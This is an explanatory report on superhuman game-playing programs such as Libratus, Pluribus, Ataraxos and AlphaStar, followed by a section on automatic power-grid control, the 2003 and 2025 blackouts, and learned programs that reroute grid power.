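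A poker hand involves several decisions, so the full method, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps separate totals for each decision point. Facebook (2019) notes that storing these totals for all of no-limit hold'em would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe. Programmers therefore group similar situations and ignore some bet sizes. They call the solution of this simplified game a blueprint.

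Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, started from such a blueprint and added two modules (Brown and Sandholm, *Libratus*, 2017). One worked out a finer strategy during a hand, and the other improved the blueprint between sessions, using bets the opponents had made. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), the real-time calculation always ran to the end of the hand. This was too slow for the first half of a hand, so Libratus looked up those moves in a table.

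The real-time calculation had to avoid the trap in Coin Toss. The simplest approach assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In one of Brown and Sandholm's examples, this leads the second player to guess heads every time, so the first player can profit by selling when the coin lands heads and letting the second player guess only when it lands tails. Their safer methods search for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off, with any hidden card, than the blueprint did. Libratus could then refine its play during a hand without adding a new weakness to its strategy.

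In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading two-player specialists over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals finished $1,766,250 in chips behind. Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a rival program, notes that professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a sizable margin, and that a player who folded every hand would lose 75.

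With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Facebook illustrates this with a game in which players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements are equilibria, but players who each pick one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced. For six-player hold'em, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon therefore set out to build a program that beat professionals in practice, whether or not it had found an equilibrium.

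The poker program Pluribus learned its blueprint strategy through self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, for less than $150. During a hand, it searched only a few moves ahead and assumed that each player could then follow the blueprint unchanged or with a bias towards folding, calling or raising. This accounted for opponents changing strategy later, which an ordinary search ignores because it gives each position at its edge a fixed value. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets with strong and weak hands stayed in balance.

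Facebook tested Pluribus at tables with five professionals and at tables where one professional faced five copies of it. A statistical adjustment removed much of the luck from the results, for example by counting only part of the winnings from a very good deal.

| Match | Hands | Machine's advantage (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus against five professionals at a time | 10,000 | about 5 |
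| Five copies of Pluribus against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 (standard error 2.2) |
| Five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 (standard error 2.0) |
| Five copies against Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 (standard error 1.0) |

Libratus won by enough to leave little doubt that it was better than its opponents, but the evidence for Pluribus is weaker. If Pluribus had no advantage over the five professionals, it would still get a lead this large about 2% of the time. Many players considered Loeliger the best in the world at this form of poker, and he lost by so little that he may have been Pluribus's equal.

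Pluribus played about twice as fast as a typical professional, but speed did not decide these matches. Its opponents had several days to look for weaknesses, and Pluribus never adapted to them. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people also try to do, though most can't do it consistently.

### Ataraxos and Stratego

Stratego is a two-player war game on a 10-by-10 board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, bombs and soldiers of different ranks. Players can see where the enemy's pieces are, but they don't learn what a piece is until it attacks or is attacked. Each attack removes at least one of the two pieces from the board. Whoever captures the enemy flag wins. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, few enough for Pluribus to consider them all, whereas Stratego allows more than 10³³ arrangements of the pieces.

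*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned entirely through self-play and chose its moves without search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and reached third place, which put it among the strongest human players but not above them.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues went further with Ataraxos, a program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Its three main parts are networks that learn to play, a network that predicts the hidden pieces, and a search that uses both.

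The first part learns through self-play, with one network arranging the pieces and another moving them. In games with hidden information, this kind of training can cycle between strategies. A program learning rock-paper-scissors may play too much rock, switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, without ever settling on an equal mixture. Sokota and colleagues prevented this by pulling the networks towards more random play and limiting how far each update could change them. The pull and the updates both started large and shrank during training. When the team weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became less varied and often easy to exploit.

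The second part is a belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. The researchers could train it on self-play games because the program running those games records the identity of every piece. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Sampling from these predictions gives complete, plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.

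The third part works during a game. Before each move, Ataraxos samples a set of plausible arrangements and tries out candidate moves in them. The move network then plays both sides for up to 40 moves in total and estimates who is winning. Ataraxos averages these estimates for each candidate. Always playing the highest-scoring move would make Ataraxos predictable, so it shifts the move network's probabilities towards the better candidates, much as a training step would, and picks a move at random using the adjusted probabilities. This took an average of 1.26 seconds a move in the match against its strongest opponent.

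The belief network's weakness is that it learned from armies that Ataraxos arranged, and people may arrange theirs differently. To help it cope with unfamiliar opponents, Sokota and colleagues switched off random parts of the network during training. They also tested the whole program against a player who had a strong incentive to look for such a weakness.

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, knowing that it would not adapt to him, and had time to prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It scored 85%, counting each draw as half a win, which would correspond to a lead of about 300 points under the chess rating formula. Sokota and colleagues caution that such ratings are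 an imperfect measure in Stratego, partly because randomised play can narrow the margins between players.

If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had less than one chance in 3,800 of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer was learning from them, but that should have helped him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered it a large handicap for Ataraxos. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has replays of all 20 games. In August 2025, Ataraxos also played 40 games against people attending the Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing 2. Those opponents varied in strength, so this result mainly shows that Ataraxos could handle different styles of play.

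Three weeks of study by a champion is a demanding test, but the attacks on KataGo were much more demanding. A program trained to beat Ataraxos might still find a weakness that Niemeijer missed.

Training cost a few thousand dollars. The playing networks took a week to train on 16 H100 data-centre chips, and the belief network took four days on 4 of them. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training the playing networks took about 1/500 as much computing as DeepNash and about 1/30 as many self-play games. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

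The same method works in other games. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses 8 pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Versions for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu* beat the best earlier programs, but those tests did not include human experts. A different program, Obscuro, plays fog-of-war chess, in which players can see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* that it is significantly stronger than the best human players.

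### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Gran Turismo

In all these games, players can stop and think, but in a real-time video game, a person who sees the right move may still lose because their hands are too slow.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map that each sees only in part. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none, although the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. It had trained against current and older versions of itself, with extra rewards that its designers wrote by hand. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the war game StarCraft II, first learned from human games and then trained in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

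AlphaStar won all ten of its games against the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz in December 2018. DeepMind stressed that AlphaStar averaged about 280 commands a minute, fewer than the professionals, and took about a third of a second to react. Critics replied that the averages were misleading because professionals make many clicks that change nothing, whereas AlphaStar wasted few commands and could briefly exceed 1,000 a minute, with precise aim, during battles. It used these bursts to pull damaged soldiers out of several fights at once. It could also see everything visible on the map without moving a camera, as people have to. In January 2019, Komincz beat a version that had to use the camera.

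DeepMind responded with stricter limits. The next AlphaStar had to use a camera and could issue at most 22 distinct commands in any five seconds, a setup that Wünsch approved. It rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the official European servers with each of the game's three factions, which is very strong but still some way from beating the best professionals. The two results come from different programs and opponents, so they can't show how much of the earlier 10–0 score came from speed, but they do show that the score doesn't prove better strategy.

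OpenAI had faced the same complaint and raised its program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds in 2018. It saw no sign that this changed how the program played, and attributed the program's strength to teamwork. The longer delay addressed only part of the complaint, because the program still received distances and health levels as exact numbers while people had to judge them from the screen.

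Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, an AI that drives simulated racing cars, lost on points in its first team event against four leading drivers in July 2021. After more training, it won the October rematch 104–52. Sophy could react in roughly 25 milliseconds, while top athletes need 200 to 250, but it changed its steering and pedals only ten times a second. Sony also tested versions with delays of up to 250 milliseconds and reported that they still set superhuman lap times. These tests are better evidence than an average command rate because they show how Sophy performs without the suspected advantage of faster reactions. But they covered only solo driving, and Sophy kept its precise control and its exact map of the course.

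### Generals.io

A more recent program played Generals.io, a game whose rules limit how fast players can act. Two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. They see only their own squares and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Each turn lasts half a second and allows each player at most one move, so a program can't issue a burst of commands as AlphaStar did.

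*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for this game that was trained in seven days on four data-centre chips. It learned from self-play alone, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained program would almost never find the enemy general by accident, so the researchers first placed the two generals a few squares apart, then gradually increased the gap to full distance.

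One part of the agent's network seems to track where the enemy general might be, although the agent has no separate belief network like the one in Ataraxos. Straka and colleagues divided the board into 64 patches and checked which one this part gave the most weight. After the armies had met, but before the agent had seen the general, that patch was the right one on 32% of turns and within one patch of the general on 79%. Random guesses would have scored 1.6% and 12%.

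The agent played on the game's public ranking ladder from April to June 2026, finishing first in all ten weekly standings and winning 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. By 20 September it had won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu. The first record is very unlikely to be luck, but a player with no advantage would do at least as well as the second about 3% of the time. Even in its better record, the agent lost roughly one game in four to a human, whereas top chess programs hardly ever lose to humans.

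The half-second turn only partly offsets the agent's speed advantage. Running on an ordinary laptop, the agent chose a move in about 32 milliseconds, so it could respond to whatever had just appeared within the same turn. A person may need 200 milliseconds or more just to react, and then has to find the right square among several hundred and enter the move. The agent also examined the whole visible board every turn, which no person can do at that pace. Straka and colleagues report no added delay. A rematch with the agent's view of the board delayed by one turn, or with turns of several seconds, would show how much of its lead depends on quick reactions.

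### General-purpose models as players

Each program described so far trained for the game it played. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to go beyond a single game. One is to reuse the training method. DreamerV3, for instance, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but trained a new network for each. The other is to reuse the trained network. NitroGen and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 each use a single network to play several commercial video games.

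Chatbot models take this further, since their makers trained them for a wide range of work. In late 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that the models had not seen before. The games have no written instructions, so a model has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning. The games also wait for each move, so reaction speed doesn't affect the comparison.

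A perfect score on a game that nobody has played before would show that a model can learn a new game quickly. It would not be superhuman in the sense that applies to chess or poker, because a new game has no human experts. Niemeijer and Loeliger each built their skill over years at one game, and a general-purpose model would have to beat players like them to match the specialist programs.

How hard a game is for a model also depends on how the model sees and controls it. Luo and colleagues contrast models that receive named objects and give high-level commands with models that work from the screen through a keyboard and mouse. The first kind may only have to decide to attack a building, while the second also has to recognise the building, select its soldiers and click in the right place before the situation changes.

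## Automatic control that keeps the power grid stable within seconds

Grid operators use machines for control mainly because machines react quickly. A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to generate it at the moment customers use it, and a serious mismatch can black out a whole country in seconds. Devices that follow fixed rules handle most disturbances, but situations their designers did not plan for contributed to major blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

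### Why supply and demand must match

In most large power stations a turbine spins a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a connected grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second (50 in Europe and Australia, 60 in North America). When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the rotors' kinetic energy makes up the difference, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Small variations are normal, but large ones cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Generators therefore disconnect automatically if the frequency strays too far, which makes a shortage worse.

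Just after a power station fails, the frequency falls at a rate of

ΔP · f / (2 · H · S)

Here ΔP is the lost generation in megawatts (MW) and f is the normal frequency. S is the total capacity of the generators still running, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds the energy stored in their rotors could supply that capacity.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30,000 MVA of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 1,000 MW of generation. Its frequency falls by 1,000 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.21 Hz a second. If nothing corrects it, the frequency drops by 1 Hz in 4.8 seconds. The stored energy gives the same figure. The rotors hold 4 × 30,000 = 120,000 megawatt-seconds, and a 1 Hz drop slows them by 2%. Because their energy depends on the square of their speed, they release about 4% of it, or 4,800 megawatt-seconds,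 which covers a 1,000 MW shortage for 4.8 seconds.

Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and normally add no inertia. If they replaced enough conventional generators to halve H, the same loss would cause a 1 Hz drop in 2.4 seconds.

### From relays to control rooms

| Layer | What it measures | What it does | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Current, voltage or frequency at one place | Disconnect a line, a generator or a group of customers | Less than 0.1 seconds for a short circuit |
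| Inertia | Nothing | Rotors release energy as they slow down | Immediate |
| Fast frequency response | Local frequency | Batteries supply or absorb power | A fraction of a second to 2 seconds |
| Governors | Speed of one turbine | Open or close its valves | Seconds |
| Automatic generation control | Frequency and flows to neighbouring areas | Adjusts selected power stations | New instructions every few seconds, full effect in minutes |
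| Dispatch | Forecast demand, offered prices, line limits | Sets each power station's output | Every five minutes in many markets |
| Human operators | Alarms, displays, phone calls | Start plants, switch lines, cut off customers | Minutes to hours |

The most common relay on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply and the relay opens the circuit breakers. It acts at once for faults on the nearest 80% of the line and after a slight delay for faults near the far end. A slower setting covers faults well beyond the line, in case another relay fails to clear them. But a heavy overload can produce a similar reading. If the voltage falls to 90% of normal and the current rises to 150%, the ratio falls to 60% of normal without a short circuit.

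Other relays respond to low frequency by cutting off demand. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, describes the Spanish settings. At 49.5 Hz and again at 49.3 Hz, relays disconnect pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs, and at 49 Hz they start to disconnect other customers. In the worked example, the frequency would reach those levels after 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 seconds.

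Governors usually stop the fall in frequency before that. On a common setting, a governor would raise a generator's output by its full capacity if the frequency dropped 5%. A drop of 0.2 Hz on a 50 Hz grid is 0.4%, so the governor adds 8% of capacity, if the generator has that much to spare. This steadies the frequency but leaves it below normal.

Automatic generation control brings it back. A computer in each control area repeatedly calculates

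area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (frequency − normal frequency)

where B is a fixed number that reflects how strongly the area's generation and demand respond to frequency. Suppose B is 1,000 MW per hertz and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. An area exporting 100 MW less than scheduled has an error of −100 − 20 = −120, so the computer tells its power stations to add 120 MW. A neighbouring area that exports 20 MW more than scheduled has an error of 20 − 20 = 0, and its computer changes nothing. Its governors are already helping with a shortage elsewhere, and the area with the shortage is the one that should correct it.

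Dispatch programs look for the cheapest combination of power stations that meets forecast demand without overloading a line. Operators must also run the grid so that it can survive losing its most important generator or line. Under the North American rules in force in 2003, they had 30 minutes after one failure to prepare for the next.

Almost all of this automation follows fixed rules. A person with the same readings and enough time could apply the relay and governor settings equally well, so the devices' advantage over people is speed, not judgement. Dispatch is a partial exception because nobody could weigh thousands of generators and line limits by hand, but it also follows a procedure people wrote. Learned systems help forecast demand, and researchers have trained others to reroute power, but the devices that act within the first seconds do not depend on them.

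### The Hornsdale battery

In December 2017, Tesla completed a 100 MW battery at Hornsdale in South Australia, then the largest of its kind. On 14 December, a coal-fired generator in neighbouring Victoria failed while producing 560 MW, and the grid's frequency fell to about 49.8 Hz. The battery began responding within a fraction of a second, before another coal-fired station, which was contracted to help, had added much power.

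The battery supplied only about 7 MW, however, or just over 1% of the loss, because its output depended on how far the frequency had fallen, and a fall to 49.8 Hz triggered only a small response. The event therefore showed how fast a battery can respond, but not that this one had saved the grid. Even at full power, a 100 MW battery would slow the fall in the worked example only from 0.21 to 0.19 Hz a second. Five such batteries, delivering full power after half a second, would nearly double the time the frequency takes to fall by 1 Hz, from 4.8 to 9.1 seconds.

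Batteries are also more precise. In a 2018 review of Hornsdale's first months, the Australian Energy Market Operator found that the battery followed instructions from automatic generation control much more closely than a steam turbine did. But for about four months in 2019, Hornsdale's owner took payment for emergency power that the battery could not deliver as promised because its settings were wrong. Those settings mattered only in emergencies, and the market operator discovered the problem after a coal-fired generator failed in Queensland that October. In 2022, a court fined the company A$900,000.

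### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the Cleveland-Akron area, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the company had no system to warn operators that it had stopped working. The server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the first server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they did not check with the control room, and the alarms still did not work. An operator first told them about the problem at 15:42.

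Meanwhile FirstEnergy lost three major lines to contact with overgrown trees, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44%. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility, AEP, had already phoned at 14:32 about a brief disconnection of the third line and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm, so they saw no problem. The rest of their computer system was still collecting accurate data, and they could have found the failed lines by checking its screens one by one, but they did not know they needed to.

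Smaller lines then began to overheat, sag and short-circuit. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which was carrying more than 120% of its rated load. Low voltage and high current had produced the reading of a distant short circuit where there was none, and the relay operated as designed. Similar relays disconnected overloaded lines in Ohio and Michigan and made the collapse spread faster. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, most of them within about three minutes.

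Operators had about an hour to prevent the blackout. From 15:05, the loss of one more line or power station could have overloaded FirstEnergy's grid. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic way to cut demand and few switches that operators could use remotely, so even a well-informed control room might have struggled if it had started late. Once the Sammis–Star line was out, the collapse was too fast for any operator to stop.

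*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that set North America's reliability standards, blames the decisions of people and organisations and rejects the failed alarm software as a cause. There is a good case for this view, since FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its power lines, its alarms had failed before, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been a second check, but its analysis software was not working properly for much of the hour before the blackout. Still, the alarm failure explains why experienced operators did nothing while their grid deteriorated. The same server failures twice stopped FirstEnergy's automatic generation control, apparently without harm.

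Automation also limited the damage. Most of New England kept its power after separating from the failing grid, partly because relays quickly cut demand to match the remaining generation.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with high voltage, not low frequency. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

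Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing across the grid. Operators in Spain and France cut Spanish exports and connected extra lines, which damped the swings but raised the voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes what followed, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds details from the full investigation.

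| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Two periods of swings |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
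| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Spanish rules required solar and wind plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected to protect their equipment.

Plant records did not capture all of these losses. Red Eléctrica could account for 834 MW that disconnected within 0.65 seconds, but the rate at which the frequency fell implied a loss of about 1,150 MW. This estimate uses the earlier formula in reverse, calculating the lost power from the measured rate.

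The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. As the frequency fell, relays cut off pumps and then other customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But cutting demand also reduced the flow through the lines, which raised the voltage further. More inertia would not have saved the grid either. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the expert panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with significantly higher inertia.

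The collapse came 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, too little time for operators to diagnose the problem and act. They had slightly longer to connect more shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier because the swings had lowered the voltage, and they had to switch each one back on by hand. They had also asked for another gas-fired power station in the south to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

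Operators had better opportunities earlier. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a power station in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another station replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica judged that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It is less clear whether this one station would have been enough, since several conventional stations that were running absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator expected of them.

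Red Eléctrica emphasises those shortfalls and argues that the Granada plant should not have disconnected, because the voltage where it joined the transmission grid was within limits. Spain's government put more of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain’s voltage control was insufficient at time of April blackout* (2025) reports the deputy prime minister's view that earlier action on voltage could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return. The expert panel, led by specialists from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators unaffected by the blackout, found no single cause and did not assign liability. Its account seems the most reliable of the three, because Red Eléctrica and the government both had an interest in who was blamed.

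Most of the proposed remedies are improvements to fixed rules. The panel recommends that grid operators automate the shunt reactors and that solar and wind plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, which they can technically already do. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap in the rules before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The panel also wants grid operators to check the protection settings at power plants, because some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and some did so instantly when a short delay might have let the voltage recover.

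## Learning programs that reroute power and assist grid operators

Grid operators usually have minutes or hours to relieve an overloaded power line, far longer than relays and governors have. The hard part is choosing among a huge number of possible remedies, so a program could outperform operators by choosing better remedies, not only by acting faster. Researchers have trained programs that keep simulated grids running for weeks, but no published study seems to have tested one against professional operators.

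### Why rerouting is cheap but hard to plan

Electricity takes every available route at once, and more of it flows through lines with less impedance (opposition to alternating current). Suppose two power stations, producing 170 MW and 130 MW, feed a substation with two lines to the same city. The short line has half the impedance of the long one, so it carries two-thirds of the power, or 200 MW. If its limit is 180 MW, it is congested, even though the long line carries only 100 MW of its 150 MW limit.

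Operators can pay one of the stations to produce less and another, nearer the city, to produce more, but this, called redispatching, is expensive. The alternative is a topology action, which changes how the grid's parts connect. Many substations have two busbars, metal conductors to which operators can attach lines, generators and customers. If operators separate the busbars and put the 170 MW station and the short line on one and the 130 MW station and the long line on the other, both lines are within their limits. The switching costs almost nothing, but it reduces the safety margin, because the larger station has no route to the city if the short line fails.

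*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) explains that a substation with N connections has 2^N possible arrangements. Half of these are duplicates with the two busbars swapped. A standard test grid with only 14 substations has 56 connections, which gives 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, arrangements of the whole grid.

Operators change one or two substations at a time, which leaves far fewer options, but the number still grows quickly. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) counts 209 single actions on a 14-substation grid and 66,978 on one with 36 substations. The larger grid allows about 4.5 billion sequences of two actions. A computer can simulate each single action, but not every sequence. Dogoulis and Cordy trained a neural network to pick out the 512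 most promising actions. Their program earned 94.6% of the reward of one that simulated every action, in about 1/200 of the time. Neither program searched through sequences. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, also found in its *Network Topology Optimisation* project that working by hand becomes more complex once two or three actions are combined.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

The French transmission operator RTE created Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition held every year from 2019 to 2023. Contestants submitted programs that controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand, sunshine and wind varied.

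*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first contest, which used the 14-substation grid. Programs could switch lines and rearrange busbars but could not change the output of power stations. An overloaded line disconnected after two steps, and programs had to wait three steps before reusing a switch. At each step, every line scored 1 minus the square of its load, measured as a fraction of its limit. Reducing a line's load from 90% to 80% therefore gained 0.17 points, while reducing it from 20% to 10% gained 0.03. A forbidden action scored zero for that step, and a cascade of failures ended the run and scored zero for all of it.

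The 2020 contest used larger grids and allowed redispatching. In one of its two tracks, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. Each run lasted up to a week and ended as soon as any customer lost power. A program scored 0 if it only matched one that did nothing, and 80 if it kept power on for every customer all week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting costs further, but no program did.

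Baidu, the Chinese technology company, won both tracks, scoring 59 points in the one with the opponent and 51 in the second. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the runner-up in the second track scored 49 with a simple program that tried 200 chosen actions in the simulator, without any learning. All the leading learned programs also simulated their actions before taking them.

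### A look-ahead program that nearly always survives

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) applies AlphaZero-style look-ahead search to the 14-substation grid. The grid has 405 possible actions, including doing nothing, or 203 after duplicates are removed. The program steps in only when a line reaches 98% of its limit. It then simulates up to 250 continuations and chooses the action that keeps the grid running longest. Hand-written rules reconnect lines and restore the normal layout when the grid is lightly loaded.

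Each run lasted up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. The main rivals used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that picks an action without searching ahead.

| Method | Average days survived | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.9 | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatching only | 5.8 | 20.7% |
| PPO, topology actions only | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| Improved PPO with hand-written rules | 25.7 | 91.80% |
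| Look-ahead search, original reward | 26.0 | 92.83% |
| Look-ahead search, survive-or-fail reward | 27.6 | 98.43% |

The last three results are averages of the best point in each of four training runs, which probably makes all three methods look slightly better than they are. The best program lost about a fifth as much time to blackouts as the improved PPO, but it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the improved PPO.

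Most of its lead came from a simpler survive-or-fail reward, which was 1 for every step in which the grid was still running and 0 if the grid failed or the program broke a rule. The original reward was higher when the most heavily loaded line had more spare capacity, and lower for each disconnected line.

The original reward can favor a plan that ends in a blackout. With no lines disconnected, it gives about 0.67 a step when the busiest line is at 90% of its limit and 0.90 at 60%. Suppose one plan keeps that line at 90% for 20 steps, while another keeps it at 60% for 16 steps and then causes a blackout. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the safe plan scores 13.4 and the failing plan 14.5. The survive-or-fail reward gives them 20 and 16, so the search selects the safe plan. Zetto and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that graded rewards divert the search toward secondary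 goals. A reward that combined four such goals had the worst result they report for any reward, with an average survival of 4,484 steps, or 56%.

How much the learning contributed is less clear. A version whose search ignored the trained network survived 7,220 steps with less training, compared with 7,250 for a version guided by the network's suggestions. Zetto and colleagues suspect that the performance may come more from the search and the hand-written physics rules than from the learned policy. The strong results of the simple rule-based program in 2020 also suggest this.

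### Are these programs better than operators?

The 98.43% figure does not show whether the program outperforms human operators, because Zetto and colleagues compared it only with other programs, on a grid small enough to draw on one page. A baseline that takes no action is a poor substitute for an operator, who would intervene.

The strongest claim about human performance comes from the 2020 contest. In one December scenario, the opponent disconnected a major line at 6 a.m. Over the next four hours, Baidu's program took 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five, and kept the grid running. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. This is a reasonable guess by people who know the work, but they did not ask any operators to try the scenario. Soon afterwards, the program failed under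 another attack, which they thought a human could most probably have handled.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) has since presented this guess as a finding. It states that researchers have developed agents "surpassing human performance" at this task, and its only source for the claim is the account of the 2020 contest.

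The rules of the contest would also handicap a good operator. A run ended when any customer lost power, so nobody could disconnect a few customers to keep the power on for the rest. Investigators concluded that doing this in Ohio would have prevented the 2003 blackout.

Fuxjäger and colleagues tested their own program on a more realistic grid with 118 substations. The program, which combined topology actions with redispatching, survived 82% of the time, compared with 75% for redispatching alone. It also cut redispatching costs by 60%, though they expect smaller savings on a real grid. They then tested plans made only of topology actions against wrong wind forecasts, for instance when wind farms produced 25% more than expected in the east and 25% less in the west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few caused much worse overloads than doing nothing.

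The closest thing to a comparison with operators comes from GridOptions, a tool built for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT. It suggests topology actions for the next day on a part of the grid with nine controllable substations. The tool calculates the flows for every permitted layout, discards the unsafe ones and looks for the best sequence through the day. It does not learn from data, although it is often described as AI. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20% compared with taking no topology action. It also reports a significant improvement on the plans that operators often consider, but gives no figures. This is some evidence that a computer can find better plans when it has an hour to search, although the operators did not plan the same days under the same conditions.

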